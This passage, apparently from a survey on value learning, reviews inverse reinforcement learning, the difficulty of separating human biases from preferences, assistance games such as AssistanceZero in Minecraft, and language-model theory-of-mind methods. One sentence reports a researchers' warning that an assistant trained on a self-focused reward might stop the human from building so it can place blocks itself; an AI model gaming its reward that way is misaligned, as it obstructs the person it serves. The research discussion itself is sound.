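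1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can compute the policy by running the planner on the reward function. The shortest program for the policy is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any compatible pair.
2. The creature of habit needs only the policy and an instruction to ignore the reward, so her pair is about as short as a compatible pair can be. The same goes for a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for doing whatever π prescribes.
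3. Reversing both the planner and the reward function takes only two minus signs, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original.
4. The true pair is probably much longer, because it has to specify every human bias in detail.

An experiment cited in support of the last step found that the final digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A full account of human planning would have to include the size of this effect for each product and person. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* makes the point more briefly, arguing that biases and preferences together contain more information than behaviour does, so behaviour cannot be enough to deduce them.

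Critics reply that the true pair can be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, because people act as they do when something in their brains represents goals and makes plans. If the shortest program for π runs the true planner on the true reward, the creature-of-habit program has to contain both, which makes it slightly longer. Any program that generates some data also contains more information than the data, so the information argument would count against ordinary science too. For example, a physicist could always say that the laws of nature are empty and that the initial conditions list every event.

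The comparison with physics is imperfect, because physicists mainly want to predict events, and the value learner in this argument can already predict everything the person does. But the reply does reveal a gap in the argument. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum length, but they only conjecture, with qualitative arguments, that the true pair is much longer.

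The reply does not deal with the minus signs. Under a simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves a hypothesis's probability. If reversing a pair takes 10 bits, the prior favours the true pair over its reverse by about 1,000 to 1. However, that figure depends on the programming language, and in some languages the reversed pair would be shorter. Observing behaviour never changes these odds. Armstrong and Mindermann also found that priors penalising slow programs do not remove the problem, since following a policy takes no longer than computing it.

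*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that utility and reward functions can't adequately represent human preferences, because some values are incommensurable and people construct many of their preferences as they go. If so, a learner with the right planner would still be looking for a reward function that doesn't exist.

### Errors that IRL tolerates

In practice, researchers choose a planner and hope that it is close enough. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate (2023) worked out which mistakes are harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse's 2025 doctoral thesis, gives the fullest statement of this theory, including necessary and sufficient conditions for a mistake to be harmless under each of the standard models of choice.

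Suppose the person turns rewards into behaviour by a rule g, while the learner assumes a rule f. The learner sees g(R*), where R* is the true reward function, and finds some R with f(R) = g(R*). The assumption f is robust to the error if, for every R*, any such R is equivalent to R*. Equivalent can mean that R and R* have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

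The table covers three common assumptions. An agent that maximises causal entropy seeks reward plus a weighted bonus for keeping its actions unpredictable.

| The learner assumes | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational choice | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong β |
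| Maximum causal entropy | Any, if an entropy-maximising agent with the same optimal policies would behave identically | A wrong weight on unpredictability |

The difference between the last two columns matters when circumstances change. Suppose three paths to the well are worth −4, −7 and −50, and a walker takes the best one 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice with β = 1 correctly infers which path is best, but it also infers that the other two are each worth 2.9 less than the best. If a flood closes the best path, the learner cannot predict which of the others the walker would prefer.

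None of the three assumptions is robust to a wrong discount factor. Suppose a person doesn't care whether she enters a certain house. A reward of 0.9 for entering and −0.1 for every later step inside explains her indifference if the discount factor γ is 0.9, because the discounted later penalties add up to exactly 0.9. If her true γ is 0.99, the same reward function makes entering and staying worth 0.9 − 9.9 = −9. An assistant that learned this reward function and planned with her true discount factor would try hard to keep her out.

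A wrong model of the environment causes similar problems. If a learner's model gives people who cross a bridge a 10% chance of falling in, the learner cannot distinguish someone who doesn't care about either outcome from someone who gains 1 by arriving and loses 9 by falling, because crossing is worth an average of 0 to both. If the actual chance of falling is 20%, crossing is worth an average of −1 to the second person.

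Skalse and Abate proved that these failures affect a very wide class of assumptions about choice, not only the standard three. The exceptions are trivial, such as worlds where actions don't affect what happens next. Restricting the possible reward functions or giving the learner a preference among them does not change the results much. But under these theorems, a tiny error in the reward function counts as a failure just as a disastrous one does, so Skalse's thesis also develops measures of how far apart two reward functions are.

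### How large the errors are

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a nearly correct model of a person leads to a nearly correct reward. They described the reward function by parameters θ and measured the human model's error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's choices and the model's.

Hong and colleagues first prove that, in any world with continuous actions and for any set of observations, there is a possible person whose choices differ arbitrarily little from the model's but whose true θ is far from the inferred one, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. They construct this person by giving her a strong attraction to exactly the actions in the data and almost none to slightly different actions. Real people are unlikely to be like this.

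Their second theorem rules such people out by requiring choice probabilities to vary smoothly with θ, a condition called strong log-concavity. It then limits the average squared error:

E[ ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ] ≤ (2/c) D

Here θ̃ is the inferred parameter, θ* is the true one, and D is the divergence, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant c measures how sharply the fit worsens as θ moves away from its best value. The learner picks the θ that fits best, so θ* can be far from θ̃ only if θ* fits much worse, and D limits how badly θ* can fit.

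The condition roughly means that once an action becomes less attractive as θ rises, it never becomes more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample, a 3-by-3 grid in which going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6 but not in between.

They also derived limits on D for particular biases. If the person's discount factor is γ* and the learner assumes γ̃, then:

D ≤ 2 |A| R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

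|A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, D is at most 500. In their grid worlds, θ lies between 1 and 4, so its squared error could never exceed 9, and this limit is useless unless c is above 100. The limit for false beliefs about the environment contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)² and has the same weakness. The experiments are therefore more informative about the size of real errors.

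In three 8-by-4 grid worlds, a simulated walker could stop at a nearby waypoint with a reward of 1 or take a more dangerous path to a goal with a reward of 3. The learner had to infer the goal's reward from walkers who were short-sighted or who underestimated the chance of slipping. As a simplified example of short-sightedness, suppose the goal is 10 steps beyond the waypoint. A walker with a discount factor of γ = 0.85 values the goal at 0.59, so it stops at the waypoint. A learner that assumes γ = 0.98 would conclude that the goal's reward is below about 1.2. In the experiments, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence D, and small divergences produced small errors.

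Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad and the learner has to infer where the pad is. They also recorded ten people playing and trained a neural network to imitate them. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the learner's model of the player from near-perfect play towards this imitation, the learner's estimate of the pad's position steadily improved. This is encouraging, but they improved the model by mixing in the same policy that stood for the human players, which researchers can't do unless they already have a good model of people.

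These findings are consistent with those of Skalse and Abate. Hong and colleagues assume that the evidence singles out one θ, and their experiments infer a single number. Skalse and Abate allow any reward for any transition, including the entry reward and later penalties that cancel out in the house example. Changing these rewards together so that they still cancel out doesn't affect the learner's fit, so c is 0 and the limit on the error is infinite. Whether a slightly wrong model of people is harmless thus depends on how much of the reward function the designer has already supplied, which in the grid worlds was everything except the value of the goal.

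### Actions, information and long-term plans

Steinhardt and Evans, in *Model Misspecification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), describe how such errors could arise with data from everyday life. One problem is deciding what counts as an action. In a video of two pilots, someone attacks one of them and he hits back by reflex. A learner that treats the blow as a choice may infer that he values hurting people. To recognize it as a reflex, the learner needs assumptions about what went on in his mind, which the video does not show. If it relies on a standard program to label actions, it adopts that program's labels without checking them.

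The learner can also misjudge what people know. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes she knew this will infer that she wanted a walk. Someone might take a useless drug because he believes it works, because he picked up the wrong bottle or because he likes its side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference. Forgetting is particularly hard to model, and a learner that doesn't account for it may infer that a person who keeps resetting her password enjoys doing so.

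Procrastination shows how a bias can reverse what a learner concludes about a person's values. Suppose a student must write a paper, which costs her 1 unit on the day she works and brings a reward of 4 the next day. She discounts hyperbolically, dividing the value of anything d days away by 1 + 2d. Working today is worth −1 + 4/3 = 0.33 to her, while working tomorrow is worth −1/3 + 4/5 = 0.47, so she puts it off. She reasons the same way every day until the deadline, when she works because waiting would mean no reward. A learner that assumes she is rational infers from her waiting on the first day that the paper is worth less than 1 to her, because a rational student who valued it more would have started at once.

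Steinhardt and Evans ran a simulation in which a student had nine days to complete a task and finished on the last day. After she had waited six days, the learner that assumed near-optimal choice was very confident that she didn't care about the task. When she finished, it attributed all her behavior to random error and returned to roughly its original estimate of how much she cared. A learner that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never became confident that she didn't care.

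Long-term plans cause a different problem. Suppose someone does 99 days of boring work to achieve something on day 100. A learner that infers she enjoys boring work predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 days out of 100. One that infers her goal correctly but gets two days wrong scores 98, so a test of predictive accuracy would favour the learner that is wrong about what she wants. The error would matter if someone offered to do the work for her, because that learner would predict that she'd refuse.

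The available data make this harder. Websites have short records of many people, and their longer records cover only part of each person's life. A site may log a student reading course notes every evening, but not the exam she passes or the job she gets as a result.

### Learning biases along with values

If people are biased in known ways, a learner can include the biases in its hypothesis space and infer them together with the values. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) built such a learner for a small town with several restaurants. It inferred how much a diner liked each restaurant, the diner's beliefs about which were open, how random the choices were, and whether and how strongly the diner discounted the future. It also considered whether the diner foresaw temptation.

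One diner heads for a vegetarian café by the shortest path but stops at a donut shop on the way. The learner infers either that this diner is very erratic or that the diner prefers the café, but not by enough to resist a donut close at hand. Another diner takes a longer route to the café to avoid the donut shop, which suggests that this diner knows about the temptation and plans around it.

People explain such walks in similar ways. In an experiment with 120 participants who had already seen the diner choose the café twice, the most popular explanations were giving in to temptation and avoiding it. When 71 others wrote their own explanations without that background, they mentioned false beliefs or a simple preference more often than temptation. The model also ranked these explanations above temptation.

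A third experiment tested whether people correct for the bias when they judge what someone wants. Fifty participants saw a diner choose donuts twice and the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the diner preferred the café, whereas a version without discounting rated donuts the more likely preference. Of the participants, 54% (±7 points) chose the café, so they may have been evenly split. Evans and colleagues had no true preferences to check against and used human judgment as the standard. Their experiments are good evidence that people consider biases, but weak evidence that they then infer the right values.

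The designers also supplied the list of biases. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to avoid needing such a list by having a neural network learn the planner itself. They used 8,000 demonstrations from twelve kinds of simulated walker in random 14-by-14 mazes. Six kinds made no random errors: one optimal, one short-sighted, one overconfident, one underconfident and two hyperbolic discounters. The other six were noisy versions of these.

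Behaviour alone cannot identify both the planner and the reward, so the researchers gave the network additional information or assumptions. In one method, it first learned the planner from 7,000 mazes with known rewards. In another, it started with a near-optimal planner and adjusted the planner and the rewards together. The table shows the share of the available reward that an agent collected by planning with the inferred rewards. The last column shows how often the learner predicted an optimal walker's next move after the walls had changed.

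| The learner's planner | Reward collected, average over all walkers | Reward collected, optimal walker | Moves predicted, optimal walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal choice | 67% | 87% | 61% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann-rational choice | 80% | 74% | 60% |
| Network, learned from known rewards | 90% | 87% | 62% |
| Network, learned with rewards from a near-optimal start | 86% | 89% | 64% |
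| Network, learned with rewards from scratch | 3% | 3% | 72% |
| Exact calculation, assumes near-optimal choice | 72% | 98% | 26% |

The fifth row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem in practice. The learner that started from scratch predicted behaviour best, even in new mazes, but the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. A designer who compared the learners only on their predictions would have chosen it.

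When a neural network did the planning, learning the planner worked better than assuming one. But the network planned only approximately. An exact calculation that wrongly assumed near-optimal choice collected 96 to 99% of the reward for four of the five biased walkers without random error, compared with 82 to 92% for the learned planners. The exact calculation's average was low because it did very badly with some walkers that made random errors, collecting only 9% of the reward in two cases. Shah and colleagues concluded that learners need some knowledge of human biases as well as data. All their demonstrations came from simulated walkers, each with the same bias in every maze, but real people's biases may be less consistent.

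More recent work has made progress on parts of the problem. Banerjee and colleagues recovered drivers' habits of attention in realistic traffic scenes, but they supplied the reward themselves. Other researchers have learned a model of people from records of how they play Minecraft. Skalse argues in a thesis that better models will help, but that no model of human choice will be completely right, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

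Biases can even help a learner that knows about them. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe a world in which two rewards lie near a hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whatever the rewards are, so her behavior reveals nothing about them. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so a learner that knows she is an optimist can tell which one she prefers.

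### Assumptions that could fill the gap

People constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some assumptions that don't come from observing behaviour, such as which goals are likely and what counts as a reasonable attempt to reach them. They call these normative assumptions.

Such assumptions can work, at least in simulation. In the maze experiments, starting from a near-optimal planner raised the reward collected from 3% to 86%, and knowing the rewards in some mazes worked about as well. However, the researchers had built the simulated walkers so that both assumptions were roughly true. It is harder to say which assumptions are true of people. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed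 about which choice between gambles was rational and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. A designer who builds in one group's assumptions may therefore misread another group's values.

What people say and feel may also be evidence. If the woman by the orchard says she regrets the long walk, the learner has some reason to think she goes around by mistake. But speaking is also behaviour, and a perverse planner might always say the opposite of what she wants. The essay *Normative assumptions* therefore proposes, but does not test, adding a rule such as "stated regret is accurate". This would rule out the perverse planner, but it would also make the learner believe polite or dishonest regret.

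Response times have more evidence behind them, from the Moral Machine study by Kim and colleagues. But a learner that uses them must assume that people hesitate because they value the options almost equally.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider looking inside the decision process. In their example, a poker player with a strong hand calls a bet. She may want to win money and think, based on her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and think, based on his confidence, that she will probably lose. These opposite goals lead to the same move, but a learner could tell them apart by the steps in her reasoning. That would work for a computer program whose parts were clearly and accurately labelled. For a person, the learner would first have to work out what the activity in her brain represents.

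Deliberate teaching could help because a teacher can choose situations in which a bias and a preference lead to different actions. The studies of word learning and of animated robots support the idea that examples a teacher chooses convey more, but neither tested whether teaching helps a learner separate biases from values. Merker and colleagues came closer to testing this with the robot arm that asked about neglected features, but the improvement was very small.

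## Learning from a very large space of goals in Minecraft

Most of the learners so far chose from a short list of candidates in a small world. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether value learning can work beyond such toy settings. They trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft, a game of placing and breaking blocks, without showing it the houses those people wanted. They estimated that there were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses.

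### Assistance games

The assistant in an assistance game acts alongside the human, whereas an IRL learner only watches. They share the reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H and a_R are the human's and assistant's actions and θ is the goal, which only the human knows. The assistant tries to maximise the expected discounted total of this reward. Because the reward depends on the human's true goal rather than the human's approval, the assistant gains nothing by only appearing helpful. It also has a reason to find out what the human wants before doing anything that could greatly reduce the reward.

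Alan Fern and colleagues described such games as "hidden-goal MDPs" in 2014, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues described them as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning" in 2016. Most of the games researchers then solved had about ten or fewer candidate rewards and took place in small grids, where the goal might be to collect lemons or gemstones. Theorists still find small games useful. The running example in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) has two possible goals, each a Tetris shape.

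Even small games are hard to solve, because how the assistant responds has to fit how the human signals. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, pairs of policies. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning algorithms with a guarantee for repeated games of this kind. In the long run, the human and assistant earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, an open question in complexity theory. The running time grows polynomially with the number of preferences, which is practical for a thousand preferences but not for 10⁴⁰⁰, so a Minecraft assistant has to exploit the similarities between houses.

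### What the number of houses measures

The game takes place in a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 locations, each containing one of ten block types, including air. Each round uses a house from a collection based on the one that accompanied *CraftAssist* (2019), a framework for Minecraft bots. People had built these houses after receiving the open-ended instruction to build any house. The human player sees the house as a transparent blueprint, and the assistant sees only what the human does. The reward for each step is the progress made:

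R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ)

Here d is the smallest number of blocks that the players must still place or break to finish the house, s is the state before the step, and s′ is the state after it. A correct placement or removal earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1. An assistant that is right with probability p therefore gains 2p − 1 on average, so it should act only when p is above one half.

Laidlaw and colleagues do not show how they reached 10⁴⁰⁰. The figure presumably counts arrangements of blocks, since a house can occupy at most 9 × 8 × 8 = 576 locations, and ten choices for each location give 10⁵⁷⁶ arrangements. Nearly all of these arrangements are random heaps that nobody would build.

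The number of possible goals is a poor measure of how hard it is to infer the right one. If every arrangement were equally likely, the blocks already in place would give the assistant no information about the rest, and its best guess about what belongs in an empty location would be right 10% of the time, however long it watched. If the house were one of 4,096 equally likely designs that the assistant knew, 12 well-chosen yes-or-no questions would identify it. The Minecraft task lies between these extremes. The test houses were not among the training houses, but they came from the same collection.

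### How the assistant plans

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a tree search through possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero can work out the result of any move because it is given the rules, but an assistant in this game isn't told what the human will do next or which blocks will earn a reward.

AssistanceZero's network predicts both from everything the players have done so far. For each location, it estimates the probability that each block type belongs there in the finished house. It also estimates the human's next action, suggests actions for the assistant and predicts the total future reward. Before each move during training, the program runs 100 simulations, each of which works as follows:

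1. It picks an action for the assistant, favouring those that did well in earlier simulations, those the network suggests and those it has rarely tried.
2. It samples a human action from the network's prediction and works out the next state.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the goals the human may have.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation the search has not visited, uses the network's estimate of future reward from there, and updates the scores of the actions that led to it.

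The assistant then favours the action that the simulations chose most often. The average in step 3 is:

R̂ = Σ p(θ | h) R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

The sum runs over all goals θ, and h is the history. Adding up 10⁴⁰⁰ terms would be impossible, but the reward depends on each location separately. If a location should contain stone with probability 0.8 and air with probability 0.2, placing stone there is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, whatever the rest of the house looks like. The network therefore needs only 1,100 × 10 = 11,000 probabilities. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner accepted false norms because it treated norms as independent, but here treating locations separately gives the exact expected reward for a single step.

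During training, the assistant played about 8 million steps with a simulated human. The network learned to predict the houses by comparing its predictions with the true blueprints, which the researchers had for every round. A version without memory made no useful contribution, because a single view of a half-built house does not show which blocks the human placed or removed, or in what order.

### Why a model-free assistant stops building

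Laidlaw and colleagues also trained assistants with PPO, a popular model-free method that makes an action more likely if it was followed by more reward than expected. These assistants easily learned to build a house they could see. When the house was hidden, they had to learn from reward alone both to predict the goal and to act on their predictions.

That reward is very noisy because it includes the results of the human's actions, and because even a sensible guess is sometimes wrong. Early in training, the clearest pattern is that placing or breaking blocks usually loses reward, so the assistant learns to do almost nothing. It then has few chances to discover which blocks would have been right.

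The table shows averages over 1,000 rounds with a simulated human and unseen houses.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's placements and removals | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 200 | |
| PPO with memory | 72% | 203 | 0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |

AssistanceZero reduced the simulated human's work by about a fifth, and the pair finished more of the house. It performed equally well when the researchers turned off the search after training, so its advantage came from what the network had learned rather than extra computation during play.

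The best version of PPO needed an extra training signal for placing the right blocks and a reward based only on the assistant's own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this kind of reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more by stopping the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

### Which simulated human to train with

An assistant that has practised only with a simulated human may fail with real people. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions, with an experienced player assisting in half of the sessions, and compared eight models of human play. Two models only pursued the reward, three imitated the recordings, and three used piKL, a method that searches for rewarding actions but stays close to what an imitation model would do.

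The table shows both reward-based models and the best model of every other kind. The second column converts each model's average prediction error into the typical probability the model gave to the action a person took when building alone.

| Model of the human | Typical probability of the person's actual action | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, trained with PPO | 1 in 200,000 | 99% |
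| Reward only, trained with AlphaZero | 1 in 940 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1 in 7 | 41% |
| Imitation with search (piKL) | 1 in 7 | 75% |
| Real people | | 80% |

The PPO model approximates Boltzmann-rational choice, the assumption behind most of the learners in earlier sections. It predicted people's actions less accurately than choosing at random from the game's roughly 20,000 actions. The imitation model predicted single actions well, but its small errors accumulated and it built too slowly. The piKL model predicted nearly as well and worked at almost the pace of real people, partly because the researchers had tuned it to do so.

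They then trained an assistant with each of the eight human models and tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with piKL models did best overall, and those trained with reward-only models did worst. The theorems on wrong human models allow for large errors in principle, and this comparison shows that a worse human model can reduce an assistant's performance in practice.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in conversation. They trained copies of a language model with different simulated users, and 283 people then compared the resulting assistants. The copy trained with a language model role-playing a user won 51% of comparisons with the original model, no better than chance. The copy trained with a simulator fitted to real users' messages won 58%. In automated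 tests, using a larger simulator produced a better assistant only when the simulator was fitted to real users' messages.

### The study with real participants

Sixteen people each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human assistant and with an assistant trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to imitate experts. The order varied, and the researchers did not tell participants which assistant they had. Participants rated each assistant's helpfulness from 1 to 5.

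| Assistant | Average rating (90% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| SFT | 1.7 ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 ± 0.4 |
| Expert human | 4.0 ± 0.5 |

People placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. They were also impressed by how it learned from corrections. In one example from Laidlaw and colleagues, the assistant had built the walls one block too high. After the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant helped remove the others.

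The study is good evidence that the assistant helps users it has never met, though only sixteen people took part. It is weaker evidence that assistance games are better than the usual ways of training assistants. The SFT assistant had recordings of only nine sessions with an expert to imitate, in addition to 10,000 simulated rounds of a human building alone. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is hard to apply here because people cannot easily judge whether a single step left or right was helpful.

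### Which parts have a moral counterpart

The assistant inferred which house a person was building. Its designers supplied a collection of houses, a model of human behaviour fitted to recordings, and a reward equal to progress towards a blueprint. Some of these components have plausible counterparts in moral learning.

The collection taught the assistant what houses are usually like, and this prior let it infer from one broken block that a whole wall was too high. Moral rules also have regularities, and a learner that expects them to apply to everyone can generalise from one scolding in much the same way. A prior can also make an assistant useful before it knows the goal. Digging a foundation helps with almost any house, and calling a doctor for an injured stranger is right on almost any moral view. When the right action depends more on the goal, timing matters. As *MindZero* (2026) notes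 of a simpler building task, an assistant that waits too long is little help, and one that commits too early may work towards the wrong goal.

The form of the reward is harder to carry over, because many values don't add up location by location. Suppose two villagers should receive equal shares of a harvest, and 3 baskets each and 7 baskets each are equally likely to be the right amount. A learner that considers each villager separately would assign a 50% chance to each amount, but it couldn't tell that giving one villager 3 and the other 7 is always wrong. It would have to represent the shares together, and the number of combinations would again become a problem.

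Training also required knowing the true goal of every simulated player. A blueprint provides that for a house, but no such record exists of a person's values. A designer could use people's choices or statements instead, but would have to assume how these relate to their values, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified.

The experiment also did not test what happens when the true goal is missing, because the network could represent any house that fitted in the grid, and the researchers shrank some larger houses to fit. Participants followed a blueprint, so they knew exactly what they wanted to build, and they did not have to consider anyone else's objections. A wrong block was also easy to remove, whereas many moral mistakes are hard to undo.

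AssistanceZero is therefore strong evidence against the claim that value learning must fail because there are too many possible goals to compute with. It provides less evidence about transfer, since the new houses came from the same collection and the world stayed the same. It provides no evidence about values that the designer's format cannot express.

### Goals without a blueprint

Later researchers have tried to replace the fixed format with goals described in words. The robot in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) updates a list of goals, such as "pick up the sponge", while a person steers its arm. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing methods for solving assistance games, including AssistanceZero, cannot handle goals in natural language. In its method, a language model proposes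 a few possible intentions, and the assistant asks a question only if the expected benefit outweighs the drawbacks of asking.

Suppose an assistant assigns a 60% probability to a user wanting tea and 40% to her wanting coffee, and the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Serving tea at once is worth 0.6 on average, and asking first is worth 1 minus a penalty for bothering her, so the assistant should ask if that penalty is below 0.4. In simulated household tasks, the method satisfied 56 to 59% of users' preferences when it had examples of other users. An assistant fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have not yet tested the method with real users.

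In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) also let the set of candidate goals grow and shrink during a conversation. They separately tested how well their method ranks candidates, using 30 multiple-choice questions in which the right answer stood in for the user's goal. When the candidates included the right answer, the method ranked it first every time. When a language model had to generate the candidates from the question alone, the top-ranked one was right 33% of the time, slightly less often than when a model answered the question directly. The questions did not concern anyone's values, but the results suggest that proposing the right goal can be much harder than recognising it.

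## Language models as a source of hypotheses and priors

Language models learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They are an obvious source of candidate goals and norms because that text describes so many customs, motives and excuses. They can also be used for other parts of the Bayesian scheme. The table illustrates four possible uses with the example of the villagers who avoid the orchard.

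| Job | What the language model contributes | What happens if it does the job badly |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing hypotheses | A list, such as a rule, a taste for the long path, or wasps | A missing explanation gets no support from any evidence |
| Supplying priors | How common each explanation is before anyone has watched | The learner needs more evidence to reach the truth |
| Estimating likelihoods | How often people would go around if there were wasps | More evidence can make the learner more confident of a mistake |
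| Making the whole inference | The most probable explanation, given a description of the walks | The answer may not follow from the model's own probabilities |

Whether a language model proposes a particular hypothesis depends on chance as well as on the model's knowledge. If a model mentions wasps in 5% of its answers, there is a 60% chance that none of ten independent answers will mention them, and an 8% chance that none of fifty will.

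### Language models inside inverse planning

One early system used a language model to estimate likelihoods. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains 600 questions about 134 videos of simulated people looking for things at home. In one video, Emily walks past a wine glass without picking it up and heads towards some cabinets and a microwave. According to a text description, the microwave contains a cupcake. The question is whether she is more likely to want the cupcake or the glass.

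BIP-ALM converts the video and text into a symbolic record of objects and actions, and takes the two hypotheses from the question. A language model then estimates how likely each action would be for someone with a given goal and beliefs. For example, if the model assigns walking past the glass a probability of 0.5 when Emily wants the cupcake and 0.02 when she wants the glass, that action favours the cupcake by 25 to 1. This estimate replaces the slowest part of inverse planning, which is working out the value of every action for every goal.

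BIP-ALM did significantly better than the systems Jin and colleagues compared it with, including GPT-4, which made systematic errors. BIP-ALM used the language models GPT-J and LLaMA 2, according to the survey *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025). However, those models had learned how people act from 1,000 synthetic videos that the researchers generated in the same way as the test videos. The assumed model of human choice was therefore correct by design, as in many toy worlds. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) later extended the approach to language models with 70 and 405 billion parameters, using smaller models with extra training to guide them. It found that accuracy rose with model size.

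*MuMA-ToM* (2024) introduced LIMP, which handles scenes with more than one person. It infers what someone believes, whether they are trying to help or hinder, and what they think the other person wants. LIMP describes everything in ordinary language instead of symbols, so its language model needs no special training, and it outperformed BIP-ALM on questions about such scenes. Researchers have tested both systems only on multiple-choice questions. Both systems take their hypotheses from the answer options, which a person wrote, and use a language model to score them.

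Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, gave the language model the other jobs as well. Given a story and a question about someone's mind, their system works as follows:

1. The language model extracts what happened and picks the mental variables that seem relevant, such as a goal or a belief.
2. It proposes a few possible values for each variable, and the system discards the implausible ones.
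3. It estimates each probability the calculation needs, including priors and likelihoods, and Bayes' rule combines them.
4. If the answer is still uncertain, the system adds another variable or an earlier part of the story and repeats the calculation.

To decide whether a larger model M is worth using for a question q, the system computes its utility:

U(M, q) = −H − α |M|

H is the entropy of the answer (a measure of uncertainty), |M| is the number of mental variables, and α is the penalty for each one. Suppose two answers are equally likely, so the entropy is 0.69. If adding a belief variable makes one of them 90% likely, the entropy falls to 0.33, and the variable is worth adding if α is below about 0.37.

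AutoToM achieved the best results at the time on several benchmarks. But its utility function rewards confidence rather than accuracy. If nobody proposes wasps as a hypothesis, a model that makes the orchard rule look certain scores higher than one that leaves it uncertain.

Another weakness is that the system has read the whole story, while each character knows only part of it. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, added a separate store of evidence for each character, containing only what that character saw, heard or did. They tested it on stories in which someone moves an object, sometimes while another character is away. The stores raised the system's accuracy on questions about the absent character's belief from 22% to 99%. Both versions always identified where the object really was, so the errors were about who knew what. With GPT-4o as its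 language model, the full system answered 95% of the *MMToM-QA* questions correctly. Much of this progress came from structure that the designers added around the language model.

### Asking for the whole inference at once

A designer could skip this machinery and simply ask a language model what someone believes or wants. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested whether such answers are consistent with one another. (Theory of mind is the ability to understand behaviour in terms of mental states.) In their first task, a character stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. The researchers asked GPT-4o to predict which container the character would open under all 243 combinations of the character's beliefs, the character's tastes and the actual contents.

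The predictions best matched a model that combines beliefs, desires and the effort of walking, which looks like evidence of understanding. The researchers then replaced the fruit with film genres and the containers with two film screenings, one starting in 5 minutes and the other in 90. Each situation in the first task has an exact counterpart in the second, so a general model of how minds work should give matching answers.

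| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two tasks |
|---|---|
| The character's action | 0.48 |
| The character's beliefs | 0.78 |
| The character's desires | 0.18 |
| Beliefs and desires together | 0.39 |

Desires, which matter most to a value learner, carried over least.

A third test compared GPT-4o's inferences with its own predictions. Suppose it predicts that a character will cross the room 80% of the time if he believes the basket holds apples, and 20% of the time if he believes it holds oranges. With equal priors, Bayes' rule implies that GPT-4o should assign 80% probability to the apples belief once he crosses the room. Its direct answers fell well short of this standard. They also fell short of a more lenient standard, which only required that the inferred mental state would lead GPT-4o to predict the observed action.

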